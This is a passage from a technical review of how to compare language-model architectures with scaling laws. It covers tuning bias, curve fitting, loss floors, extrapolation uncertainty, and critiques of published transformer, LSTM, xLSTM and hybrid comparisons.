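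The loss differences behind this disagreement are small. Wen and colleagues measured the speedup of 1.1 with 1.2 billion parameters and 193 billion tokens. At this scale, using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, speedups of 1.1 and 1.4 differ by only about 0.013 nats in loss. Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings with a full search for AdamW at that model size, on a shorter run, and found them within 0.003 nats of the best. A somewhat larger error for Muon could explain much of the decline. Qiu and colleagues halved and doubled the learning rate and weight decay for all four optimizers in their larger models, and none of the changes improved the loss.

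That strengthens their case for a persistent gain, but the studies also differ in data, batch size and training length, so tuning may not explain everything. Both gave every model 32 layers. Chen and colleagues likewise found a constant advantage for Muon over Adam when only width grew, but a shrinking one when depth and width grew together. A constant speedup at fixed depth may therefore not hold when larger models are also deeper.

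Sharing a rule is sometimes nearly harmless. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the fitted learning-rate exponents were about -0.52 for AdamW and -0.42 for Muon in the same architecture. If the experimenter uses AdamW's exponent for Muon, Muon's learning rate is too low by a factor of 1.6 after a hundredfold increase in parameters. Given ArchSpace's sensitivity for Qwen3.5, that error would raise the loss by about 0.003 nats. In the example with identical architectures, it would change the multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs by only about 2 per cent.

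Researchers also disagree about whether optimizers can change the exponent. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports nearly identical exponents for AdamW, Muon and a Muon variant. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) found that the exponent varied with the optimizer in a simplified regression model, but left open whether the result applies to language models.

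Mistuning can reverse the trend with size. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) studied a version of Muon that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. When both methods used one shared setting, the new version's lead shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte as the models grew from 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. When Xin tuned each method at each size, the lead grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051.

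The shared weight decay was too strong for both methods, but it hurt the ordinary version more. As the models grew, the best values moved closer to the shared setting, so this extra harm shrank, which hid the small increase in the real advantage. It is less certain that the tuned lead grew than that the untuned lead shrank. The growth is only 0.0015 bits per byte, the two larger sizes have one seed each, and some of the fitted optima lie outside the tested range.

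## Fitting the curves and extrapolating the comparison

Even with well-tuned models, the experimenter has only a few losses for each architecture and must fit a curve to them. Most reasonable curves agree within the measured range, but small choices in the fit can change which architecture seems better outside that range.

### From training runs to a compute multiplier

The first step in fitting is choosing which runs to include. A curve of loss against compute needs only the lowest loss at each budget, while a fit of the whole surface L(N, D) needs the best loss for each pair of model size and token count. Lourie and colleagues also dropped the two shortest of their eight training lengths, which fitted the formula poorly. To keep such choices from making the result look better than it was, they fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to choose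 between methods, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. When two architectures are compared, the same exclusions need to apply to both.

A curve can be fitted by minimising errors in the loss, measured in nats, or errors in its logarithm, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. The choice usually matters little for total loss, which often changes by only 20 or 30 per cent along a ladder. Taking the logarithm matters more for reducible loss. An error of 0.004 nats is 0.4 per cent of a reducible loss of 1.00 but 0.9 per cent of one of 0.44, so the same noise affects the fitted line more when it occurs in the largest models.

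Many researchers replace squared error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for larger ones. Wang and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of the loss, with the change from quadratic to linear at an error of about 0.1 per cent. A point off by 1 per cent then counts 19 times as much as one off by 0.1 per cent, compared with 100 times under squared error. On their two ladders, squared error gave almost identical fits. With only five points, the Huber loss can also underweight a real bend at the end of the ladder as if it were an outlier.

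A fitting program can stop before it finds the best curve, as the original Chinchilla program did. Wang and colleagues run theirs from several random starting points and keep the best result.

The next step is to test the curve on larger models left out of the fit. In Lourie and colleagues' main experiment, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character, or 0.014 nats per token. That error is small for a curve fitted to models at most an eighth of that size, but it is nearly half the gap between designs A and B in the opening case.

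The comparison also needs an interval on the compute multiplier. The bootstrap estimates one by imitating repeats of the experiment:

1. At each size, draw a new sample from the trials already run, and find its lowest loss.
2. Refit the curves of both architectures.
3. Calculate the multiplier at each budget of interest.
4. Repeat about a thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the multipliers.

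A full-size sample of the trials, drawn with replacement, includes the original best trial about 63 per cent of the time, so the lowest loss varies less across such samples than it would across fresh searches. Smaller samples drawn without replacement are more realistic, though a little pessimistic. If there is only one run per size, the experimenter can add random noise to each loss, with the same spread as the measured variation between seeds, and refit the curve.

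The compute multiplier needs its own interval, which separate intervals on the two curves do not provide. Suppose each curve's loss at 10^20 FLOPs has a standard error of 0.003 nats. If the errors are independent, B's multiplier of 1.45 has an interval of about 1.3 to 1.6. If the errors are positively correlated, for example because both fits use the same floor, the interval is narrower. The same errors in loss produce a wider interval at larger scales, where the curves are flatter. At 10^25 FLOPs, they would make the multiplier uncertain by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

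### How the floor controls the extrapolation

The irreducible loss, or floor, and the exponent can compensate for each other. A lower floor leaves more reducible loss, which must then fall more slowly to pass through the same points. Design B has a floor of 1.80 and an exponent of 0.178. Suppose the experimenter assumes a different floor and refits the rest of the formula to five losses between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs:

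| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent | Largest misfit | Predicted loss at 10^22 | Predicted loss at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 0.154 | 0.005 | 1.964 | 1.791 |
| 1.80 | 0.178 | 0 | 1.994 | 1.857 |
| 1.85 | 0.193 | 0.003 | 2.011 | 1.893 |

The fitting errors are about as large as the variation between random seeds, so the five losses cannot reliably rule out any of these floors. But the predictions differ by 0.05 nats at 10^22 FLOPs and 0.10 at 10^25.

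Seed noise of 0.004 nats gives the exponent a standard error of about 0.002 if the floor is known. If the floor has to be fitted too, the standard error rises to about 0.014, which is as large as the difference between the exponents of A and B. The fitted floor has a standard error of about 0.05 nats.

Lourie and colleagues saw the same thing in real training runs when they made several independent estimates of one scaling law, each from 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data but spread apart beyond it, because the estimated loss floors varied widely. They point out that extrapolating far enough means comparing two estimates of the floor, which are unreliable until the losses begin to level off.

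Even when the loss floor is known, errors grow with the distance of extrapolation. With four evenly spaced sizes, a 1 per cent error in the largest model's reducible loss becomes a 2.2 per cent error in the predicted reducible loss five steps beyond the largest size.

### Pre-norm and post-norm transformers

When Lourie and colleagues compare pre-norm and post-norm transformers, the predicted winner at large scale depends on how they treat the floor. The original 2017 transformer was post-norm. Pre-norm versions followed in 2018 because they trained more stably, but in 2019 Nguyen and Salazar still found post-norm better for translation with plentiful data. The question was largely settled only in 2020, when Xiong and colleagues showed theoretically that pre-norm has better-behaved gradients at the start of training. Lourie and colleagues could therefore check their small-scale predictions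 against a known answer.

The numbers of trials were:

| Parameters | Pre-norm | Post-norm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 128 | 511 |
| 34 million | 128 | 512 |
| 134 million | 128 | 128 |

For each trial, the researchers drew the number of layers, the number of heads and the training settings at random. They reused the pre-norm draws for post-norm, then added more at the two smaller sizes because post-norm was harder to tune. They fitted the laws to results from those two sizes and tested them on the largest.

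Before comparing the curves, the researchers ran four diagnostics. First, they used the formula for how losses spread near the best settings to check whether the search had come near the optimum. It seemed to have done so for both designs, but at 134 million parameters they fitted the formula to the best half of the fully trained pre-norm runs and only the best tenth of the post-norm runs. Second, they checked whether tuning became easier with size. Pre-norm losses increasingly bunched up near the best value, while many post-norm losses stayed bunched around a worse one. Third, they found that equal loss meant similar accuracy on several easy tests for both designs. Finally, they compared the laws' predictions with the held-out losses. The pre-norm law predicted them very well, but the post-norm law did less well, probably because its models needed still more tuning.

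They then refitted both laws to all three sizes. Pre-norm was ahead throughout the measured range. When each design had its own floor, the post-norm curve overtook the pre-norm curve at sizes beyond those tested. When the two shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead and its lead grew with compute. The two kinds of fit had predicted the held-out size about equally well, so that test gave no reason to prefer either.

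Lourie and colleagues favoured pre-norm because it was easier to tune and performed better in the range where the scaling laws were most reliable. Later practitioners have also favoured pre-norm, but this doesn't prove that the floors are equal, because pre-norm's main benefit is stable training in deep networks and nobody tested the predicted crossing with equally well-tuned large models.

### Shared and separate floors

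One reason to fit a shared floor is that both architectures predict the same text with the same tokenizer, so the unpredictability of that text sets the same lower limit for both. If both can approach this limit as they grow, their floors should be equal. Sharing the floor also removes a parameter that the data determines poorly. In the example above, the difference between two separately fitted floors would have a standard error of about 0.07 nats, more than twice the gap between A and B.

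The argument for separate floors is that a real architecture may never approach the limit. According to *How to scale your HEP ML models*, the floor depends on the architecture family, the inputs and the optimizer together, and training may miss the best possible predictor even with unlimited data. In its jet experiments, a model that received only the particles' four-momenta was already close to its floor, at a much higher loss than models with fuller inputs. An architecture that discards information could behave the same way. For example, a language model limited to the last 512 tokens can't use anything earlier, however large it becomes.

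If the true floors differ, a shared one pushes the difference into the exponents. Design A's losses, 2.80 at 10^18 FLOPs and 2.27 at 10^20, fit two descriptions that differ by at most about 0.004 nats between those budgets:

| Description of A | A's floor | A's exponent | B's multiplier at 10^22 | B's multiplier at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same floor as B | 1.80 | 0.164 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Same exponent as B | 1.85 | 0.178 | 3.0 | 34 |

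B wins in both cases, but the size of its advantage at 10^25 FLOPs is almost unknown.

A shared floor is the better default for two transformers that see the same context and differ in a small component. If the architectures differ in how much earlier text they can use, separate floors are at least as plausible. The experimenter can fit both versions and repeat the shared fit with several fixed floors. If the ranking at a larger budget changes between these fits, the experiment has not determined that ranking.

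### A test with a known floor

Nobody knows the true floor for real text, so *How to scale your HEP ML models* includes an artificial problem with an exactly known floor. A fixed network with random parameters, the teacher, turns random inputs into outputs, and the experimenters add noise with a variance of 0.01. Student networks of increasing width learn to reproduce the noisy outputs. No student can predict the noise, so the lowest possible expected loss is 0.01.

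The curve of lowest loss against compute had three stages: a steep early descent, a long straight stretch on logarithmic axes, and a bend close to the floor. A curve fitted to the last stage gave a floor of 0.0101. The usual additive formula for L(N, D), fitted to all the runs at once, gave 0.011, about 10 per cent too high. Its losses along the straight stretch were also lower than those measured, because one set of constants could not match all three stages.

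The paper recommends fitting the frontier directly, which requires no assumption about models away from the optimum. But that fit found the floor only because the runs had almost reached it. The losses on the straight part of the curve did not indicate where it would bend. The full jet tagger is still on the straight part of its curve, so the paper does not consider the tagger's floor reliably measurable.

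### Additive and coupled surfaces

The additive formula assumes that the gain from a larger model does not depend on how much data it sees. A coupled surface drops that assumption by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

L = E + (A/M^a + B/D^b)^k

Here M is the training compute per token, which Wang and colleagues use in place of the parameter count. With k = 1, this is the additive formula. With k below 1, more data makes a larger model more useful, and the reverse. The fits gave k = 0.51 for Qwen3.5 and 0.40 for OLMo3, with these average errors:

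| Architecture | Additive surface | Coupled surface |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.48% | 0.13% |
| OLMo3 | 0.62% | 0.11% |

At 10^20 FLOPs, the additive errors would be 0.013 and 0.017 nats, compared with a gap of 0.034 between the architectures. The errors were also largest at the lowest and highest budgets, which have the most influence on the slope.

These errors are for the same points that Wang and colleagues fitted, where an extra constant can hardly increase the error. Tests on larger held-out models are better evidence, and Wang and colleagues list three from earlier work. The coupled surface cut the average error from 5.17 to 0.70 per cent in one test, but only from 2.46 to 2.31 per cent in another. In the third, it cut errors in the loss itself from 0.0174 to 0.0056. The coupled form seems to be the better surface, though its advantage varies a lot between datasets.

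Both architectures need to be fitted with the same functional form. The exponent of the coupled frontier is k × ab/(a + b), so the values of a and b from a coupled fit are not comparable with those from an additive fit. One can still compare the frontier exponents, though it is better to compare the multipliers.

### Crossing curves

Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, calls the point where two scaling curves cross a "scaling law crossover". When curves cross, a method that helps small models may hurt large ones, and Xiao asks how to compare methods at a size where researchers can do only one training run.

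A fitted crossover is a weak answer, because its position is very uncertain. For two curves with the same floor, it lies at

C = C0 × (A1/A2)^(1/(g1 - g2))

The earlier example had one rival with a better constant and another with a better exponent. The exponents were 0.20 and 0.21, and the curves crossed at about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOPs. If the difference between the exponents is uncertain by ±0.003, the crossing could be anywhere from 5 × 10^19 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPs.

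The curves that Wang and colleagues fitted in ArchSpace are a real example. Qwen3.5's predicted lead over OLMo3 shrinks from 0.050 nats at 10^18 FLOPs to 0.026 at 10^20 and 0.002 at 10^21. If that trend continued, OLMo3 would overtake Qwen3.5 soon afterwards, but the test runs beyond the ladder suggest that Qwen3.5's lead is larger than the curves predict. The larger Qwen3.5 test model, trained with 4.4 × 10^20 FLOPs, finished 0.008 nats below its predicted loss, while the larger OLMo3 model, trained with 9.8 × 10^20, finished 0.012 nats above its prediction. These errors are small, but together they are ten times the gap predicted at 10^21 FLOPs. If they also applied at that budget, Qwen3.5 would lead by about 0.022 nats. Each test used only one recipe, so some of OLMo3's shortfall may come from its settings.

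A crossing inside the measured range is much stronger evidence than an extrapolated one, as long as each architecture leads on its own side of the crossing by more than the seed noise at more than one budget.

Test scores are noisier than loss. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, changing the random start or data order moved benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 per cent, while architectures differed by only 1 to 2 per cent. If one run's accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the difference between two single runs is uncertain by about 2.8 points in either direction. Allen-Zhu instead trains models on artificial tasks that isolate one skill, such as following a long chain of links, where architectures differ more clearly. These tasks help explain how architectures differ, but a scaling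 comparison on ordinary text still needs repeated runs or a less noisy measure such as loss.

### Points that do not belong on the curve

A ladder can start at budgets too small for a reliable fit. In the jet experiments of *How to scale your HEP ML models*, the loss at first fell steeply because of extra data, while even a tiny model had more capacity than it needed. In a simplified version of the task, one small network gave the lowest loss at every budget until the dataset reached about 100,000 jets. The full tagger left this stage at a few hundred million jets, or around 10^17 FLOPs. Including points from this stage makes the exponent look too large. If one architecture leaves the stage later than the other, these points can also create a false difference in slope.

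The usual sign that a ladder starts too low is that the smallest model tested has the lowest loss at several neighbouring budgets. If this happens at only one budget, the sweep may just need a smaller model. At 10^18 FLOPs, for instance, the smallest Qwen3.5 model on the ArchSpace ladder had the lowest loss, but the next size's loss was only 0.006 nats higher. To check, the experimenter can drop the lowest budget and refit both curves. If the difference between the exponents changes by more than its uncertainty, the ladder may start too low, or the smallest models may be badly tuned.

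Losses measured before the final learning-rate decay should not be used to fit the curve either. Wang and colleagues compared recipes for training Qwen3.5 in long runs, and the recipes' ranking changed during the decay, which lowered the loss by between 0.09 and 0.18 nats. That benefit varied between recipes by more than twice the loss gap between Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 at 10^20 FLOPs, so two architectures that respond differently to the decay could easily change places. Lourie and colleagues cut the squared error of their predictions for the largest models by 98 per cent by using fully decayed runs.

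### What a defensible extrapolation looks like

A careful claim separates what the experimenter measured from what the curves predict. For the opening case, if the further runs and checks turned out well, it could read:

> On this text, with the published recipes and search ranges, A needed 1.45 times as much compute as B to reach a loss of 2.27 (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 1.6). At 10^21 FLOPs, the loss gap between held-out runs of the two designs was within 0.005 nats of the prediction. At 10^22 FLOPs, the predicted compute multiplier is 2.1 if the curves share a loss floor and 3.0 if each has its own, and B leads in at least 95 per cent of resamples with either fit.

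The held-out test checks the predicted gap because errors in the same direction largely cancel, while errors in opposite directions add up, as they did for Qwen3.5 and OLMo3. The prediction extends only ten times beyond the largest run, which is similar to the distance Wang and colleagues tested and less than the 64-fold increase in compute over which Lourie and colleagues checked their law. Estimating a multiplier at 10^25 FLOPs would mean extrapolating ten thousand times beyond the largest run, and the result would depend mostly on the assumed floor. If B led with a shared floor and lost with separate ones, as pre-norm did, the experimenter could still report the measured lead but not a ranking at larger scales.

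## Judging published claims that one architecture scales better

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell faster with size for transformers than for LSTMs, because transformers made better use of long contexts. A year later, Droppo and Elibol found a steeper curve for transformers in speech processing. Both exponents are hard to check because neither paper specifies its curve-fitting method, according to *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling research by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025). The later study by Gundlach and colleagues is documented well enough to examine in detail.

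### Transformers and LSTMs

The multiplier grows from 7.9 to 29 in that study because the fitted exponent is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, with a shared loss floor of 1.9. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore raises the multiplier by a factor of about 2.4.

Each architecture was a one-parameter family indexed by width:

| | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
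| Largest width | 256 | 384 |
| Layers | Width divided by 16 | 1 |
| Parameters | 1.6 to 29 million | 1.6 to 20.5 million |
| Share of the largest model in the token table | 44% | 94% |
| Tokens over which training can trace an error back | 128 | 32 |
| Learning rate | Fitted to its own sweep | Fitted to its own sweep |

The token table has a row for each of 50,257 tokens, so it takes up 19.3 million parameters in the largest LSTM and leaves only 1.2 million for the recurrent layer, compared with about 16 million in the layers of the largest transformer. The table also produces the output probabilities, so most of the computation in a wide one-layer LSTM goes into the output rather than into processing the text. This shape rule could by itself flatten the LSTM's curve.

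Gundlach and colleagues checked the rule by training a second ladder of two-layer LSTMs with their own learning-rate sweep. These did worse than the single-layer models at every size and had a lower exponent. That rules out the simplest alternative, but Melis and colleagues' best LSTM had more than two layers and beat their single-layer one by about 0.02 nats. Nobody has tested whether that gain would grow with model size on this ladder.

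The researchers tuned the learning rates carefully, trying eight at each of 11 widths for each architecture and fitting a power law to the best ones. But the trial runs used about one token per parameter, while the final runs used 40. Under the square-root rule in Complete(d)P, a run 40 times as long needs a learning rate about six times lower, so the fitted rates would be too high. This error applies to both families, so it affects the comparison only if they respond to it differently. The LSTM sweep also stopped at a width of 256, so the rates for the four widest LSTMs are extrapolations. Batch size and weight decay stayed constant within each family.

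The researchers took the lowest loss at each budget from whole training curves, so many of the fitted points come from before the learning rate had finished falling. This is harmless only if both architectures gain about equally from the rest of the learning rate decay.

The range of compute is also narrow. The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOPs by the usual count, and according to the fitted curve, an LSTM would need several times that to reach the loss at which the multiplier is 29. The multiplier of 7.9 is for a loss that the transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOPs, but the fit uses only points above 10^16. Read directly from the training curves, the multiplier at that loss is 5.9.

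For the two true exponents to be equal, the LSTMs' excess loss from poor tuning would have to grow by about 6 per cent of the reducible loss over a tenfold increase in compute, or 0.17 nats at the top of the ladder. By comparison, a learning rate wrong by a factor of four raised the ArchSpace models' loss by about 0.03 nats. Very small models are more sensitive to tuning. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM in this study from 6.5 to 5.9. But poor tuning could explain the result only if the loss it caused grew with model size and was mostly confined to the LSTMs. The transformer therefore probably has the better exponent at these sizes, but the difference of 0.026 is only a rough estimate.

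Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that extensive searches at every scale might improve the LSTM's scaling, and that good settings for transformers took the field years to find. Their transformer exponent agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, so there is no similar check on the LSTM curve.

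The current transformer and the version without later refinements had nearly equal exponents, 0.093 and 0.089. A gap this small is little evidence that either one scales better, since learning-rate drift alone produced a gap of the same size in the earlier example with identical architectures.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The LSTM's exponent has a large influence on estimates of how much better training methods have become. *Algorithmic progress in language models* put the gain in compute efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild that figure from individual innovations. At a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, they arrived at 3,360:

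| Source of the gain | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 352 |
| Dividing compute between parameters and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend | 3.7 |
| Innovations with a constant multiplier | 2.6 |

The factor of 352 comes from extending the LSTM and transformer curves about 100,000-fold beyond the largest LSTM run. The appendix shows how the total changes when the gap between the exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller. If the changed curve still passes through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the curve's coefficient stays fixed instead, the total ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but the predicted losses within the measured range also change.

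A 25 per cent change in the gap between the two exponents is about 0.0065. Over a tenfold range of compute, an error of 1.5 per cent in the reducible loss is enough to cause that change. For the largest LSTMs, this error is about 0.04 nats. The exponents' confidence intervals are at most ±0.001, but they cover only the scatter of points around the fitted line. The researchers expect tuning to contribute more uncertainty than the fit.

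The more reliable lesson is that a multiplier measured at one scale does not carry over to another. At 10^16 FLOPs, the same reconstruction gives a total gain of only about 20x. Multiplying separately measured gains can also mislead. On small models, the gains from individual improvements since the LSTM multiply to 21.7x, but using the improvements together gave 7.9x.

Even with exact exponents, the measured rate of progress would depend on the reference architecture. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with budgets that grow 4.1-fold a year. Its efficiency appears to rise by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, although nobody has invented anything new. It doesn't rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant multiplier of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. That assumption is open to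 question, since Chen and colleagues cite scaling laws from 2024 in which the advantage over ordinary transformers grows with the budget.

### Ten architectures under one recipe

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, an influential early comparison of many designs, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2023) trained more than 100 models with up to 40 billion parameters. They concluded that the standard transformer scaled best, even though it did not always have the lowest loss.

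Every model trained for 524,288 steps with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Models of every size therefore trained on the same number of tokens, so the curves show the benefit of a larger model rather than the compute-optimal frontier. Most designs also used the standard transformer's sizes, which follow no single shape rule. The fifth size has a larger feed-forward part and larger attention heads than the fourth, but the same depth and width.

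Some designs needed improvised scaling rules. For the Universal Transformer, a looped model, the researchers first increased the number of passes. When that didn't help, they made the feed-forward part of the largest model more than ten times as wide as in the next size down. For the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design, they say they scaled the largest version in a "pretty sub-optimal way". That version has 29.6 billion parameters and a higher loss than the one with 3.9 billion.

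The reported slopes are also not scaling exponents. For the standard transformer, the figure of 0.54 is the fall in loss, in nats, for each tenfold increase in compute. A design that starts with a high loss has more room to fall, so this measure can reward poor small models. The next table compares the published slopes with lines through only the four smaller sizes in the paper's results:

| Design | Published slope | Slope over four smaller sizes | Loss at the fourth size |
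|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.54 | 0.59 | 1.61 |
| Mixture of Softmaxes | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.56 |
| Performer | 0.25 | 0.49 | 2.16 |
| Universal Transformer | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

The slopes depend on which models are used to fit the line. The published fits probably also include models with other depths and widths. The Universal Transformer has the steepest slope over the smaller sizes, mainly because its smallest model performed so poorly.

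The Mixture of Softmaxes, which combines several output distributions, had a lower loss than the standard transformer at all five sizes. Its published slope is lower partly because of the largest model, which has the same 2.9 billion parameters as the largest standard transformer but is listed as using 1.75 times as much compute. Over the smaller sizes, the two slopes are nearly equal.

The Performer replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute, and at the fourth size its loss was 0.55 nats higher than the standard transformer's. A moderately wrong learning rate is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But Tay and colleagues note that untried settings might make some of the designs work at larger sizes. The study is good evidence that a ranking at one size may not hold at another, but weak evidence about any particular scaling exponent.

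### Recent recurrent and hybrid models

Newer recurrent designs compete with transformers at much larger compute budgets. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared a Llama-2-style transformer with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM that can process many tokens in parallel during training. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs for a single run. The xLSTM had the lower loss at equal compute, over a compute range of almost five powers of ten.

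Both designs used a training recipe derived from that of an earlier xLSTM with 7 billion parameters, so the settings are more likely to suit the new design than the baseline, which is the reverse of the usual bias. The transformer's best model size grew with compute at the same rate as in the work of Porian and colleagues, which provides one outside check on the baseline. But a baseline can have the right growth rate and still have a loss that is slightly too high at every size.

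Much of the xLSTM's advantage seems to come from using less computation per parameter. At their best sizes, both designs had nearly the same loss for the same number of parameters, but the xLSTM could have more parameters within each compute budget. The main experiments used texts of 8,192 tokens, a length at which full attention requires a lot of computation. If the software skips later tokens, comparing tokens with one another adds about 89 per cent to the computation of a transformer with a width of 768, but only 17 per cent at a width of 4,096. At a fixed text length, the xLSTM's saving from avoiding these comparisons shrinks as the models get wider. Its advantage would also be smaller against a transformer like OLMo3, which limits attention in most layers to nearby tokens.

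The comparison in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) instead favours the baseline, as full reuse does in ArchSpace. In the hybrid model, three of every four layers are recurrent and the fourth uses attention. The researchers trained it, a fully recurrent model and the Olmo 3 transformer at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, giving all three the transformer's depth, width, number of heads and optimizer settings. The hybrid had a lower loss despite this disadvantage, so the result is convincing.

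The claim about scaling needs more care, because the researchers found no statistically clear difference between the exponents when they fitted the additive formula L(N, D) to each design. They then set both exponents to 0.22 for every design and fitted the remaining parameters. The coefficient of the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid (95 per cent interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). If nothing else differed, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach the same loss at any model size.

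*Olmo Hybrid* also projects that the saving in tokens will grow from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. This projected growth depends on differences in exponents, loss floors and other coefficients that the data can't establish. The evidence for the lead itself is stronger. At 7 billion parameters, the hybrid finished with a loss of 2.14 after 5.5 trillion tokens, while Olmo 3 finished with 2.17 after 5.9 trillion.

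Training length can also matter. *Complex KDA* (2026) compares recurrent and hybrid models with a transformer, and reports that their lead over the transformer shrank when small models were trained on far more tokens than is compute-optimal. The fitted exponents did not clearly show this decline. A single multiplier taken from the compute-optimal frontier would therefore be a poor guide for a developer who plans to train a small model for a long time.

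### Does architecture change the exponent?

Hestness and colleagues (2017) found similar power laws across several domains and reported that better architectures shifted the curves without changing their exponents. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that exponents in machine translation stayed stable when the architecture or the data noise changed.

These experiments were mainly about the benefit of more data, but the frontier exponent g = ab/(a + b) also depends on the benefit of more parameters, so a new design could scale better even if its data exponent b doesn't change. For example, if b stays at 0.366 but a rises from 0.348 to 0.40, g rises from 0.178 to 0.191, nearly as large a difference as the one between A and B in the opening case.

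*Neural Scaling Universality* proposes reasons for fixed exponents. In its account, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time because of how networks convert their outputs into probabilities. It falls in inverse proportion to width because the network has to pack more concepts into each list of numbers than the list has entries, so the concepts interfere with one another. It falls in inverse proportion to depth because the layers act like repeated estimates whose errors average out. Together, these relationships would fix the compute exponent at 1/6, so the architecture would affect only the coefficients.

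The paper presents this as a hypothesis that still needs verification, and its own analysis suggests that an architecture could change the frontier exponent by changing how layers work together. If successive layers acted as small steps of one smooth transformation, the depth term would fall as 1/depth³ instead of 1/depth. With the best shape at every size, the exponent would then be 3/16, or about 0.19, instead of 0.17. The boundary operator tested by Chen and colleagues acts on this interaction between layers, and its advantage grew only when larger models were also deeper.

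The LSTM result does not refute the hypothesis either. The hypothesis is about large, well-trained networks, and models with a width of 256 may be too small for it to apply.

The theory in *Olmo Hybrid* also predicts different coefficients with equal exponents. The experiments are consistent with that prediction but can't confirm it. Before the researchers fixed the exponents, the fits implied frontier exponents of about 0.115 for the transformer, 0.111 for the hybrid and 0.101 for the fully recurrent model. The uncertainty is wide enough that all three could be equal, or could differ by as much as the differences under dispute.

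On the other side, *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) cites a study of neural force fields, which predict the forces on atoms. In that study, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026) found that equivariant networks had different exponents from ordinary networks for parameters, data and compute. Rotating a molecule automatically rotates the forces an equivariant network predicts, whereas an ordinary network has to learn this from examples. Building in this symmetry could do more than save a constant factor, because rotation accounts for three dimensions of variation in the data, and some theories predict faster scaling when the data have fewer dimensions. Another study that Wang cites found that convolutional networks scaled faster than transformers on artificial languages whose structure suited convolutional networks.

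Wang argues that a scaling exponent is a property of the combination of architecture, training method and task. To test this, Wang proposes comparing two systems on two tasks to see whether the system that scales faster on one task also does so on the other. The test would also help with the tuning problem, because an architecture with generally poor settings should fall behind on both tasks. If each system was tuned for each task, a reversal would therefore be harder to explain by poor tuning.

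Some reported changes in scaling exponent are much larger than those in language models. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports a training exponent 2.08 times that of the previous design. A small tuning error couldn't explain a doubling, but the way the models grow might. If they improve by processing longer user histories, and the new design makes attention compute proportional to the length instead of its square, the exponent per FLOP doubles even if each extra item in the history helps no more than before. The compute saving is real, but it is little evidence of how the designs would compare if both models grew in width or depth.

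The tuning objection affects these findings to very different degrees:

| Finding | What could explain it away | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers beat LSTMs at the same compute | An error of about 0.6 nats at 10^17 FLOPs | Yes |
| Transformers have a better exponent than LSTMs | An LSTM error that grows by 0.17 nats per tenfold increase in compute | Probably, for small models |
| Training became 3,360 times as efficient | An error of 0.04 nats changes the total about sevenfold or more | Only as a rough estimate |
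| The standard transformer has the best slope of the designs Tay and colleagues tested | The choice of sizes and the shared recipe | No |
| xLSTM beats a Llama-2-style transformer | A recipe that suits xLSTM better | Probably, for long texts |
| The Olmo hybrid beats its transformer | Little, since the recipe came from the transformer | Yes, as a lower loss |
| Growing transformers and the boundary operator improve the exponent | For the operator, an error of about 0.012 nats at one end of the ladder | Provisionally, for the depth and width rule tested |
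| Equivariance improves the exponent of force fields | Unequal tuning along the two ladders | Plausibly, if each design had its own search at both ends |

Architecture can probably change the scaling exponent, at least when it changes which information a model can use or how its layers interact. For small changes to a standard transformer, it is better to start by assuming the exponents are equal, because the claimed differences are usually no larger than plausible tuning errors.

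### What a paper should report

Papers often omit the information readers need to judge these claims. Of the 51 scaling papers in the survey by Li and colleagues, 40 described their training procedure, 28 described their curve-fitting procedure and 19 provided analysis code. Only 17 released their measured scores or the trained models.

For the survey, the researchers also tested the learning rate directly. They fitted scaling laws to models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters, first using the best rate for each size and amount of data, then using one rate throughout. The resulting laws differed widely. Using the largest model's best rate throughout gave the lowest fitting error, so a close fit is not evidence that the models were well tuned.

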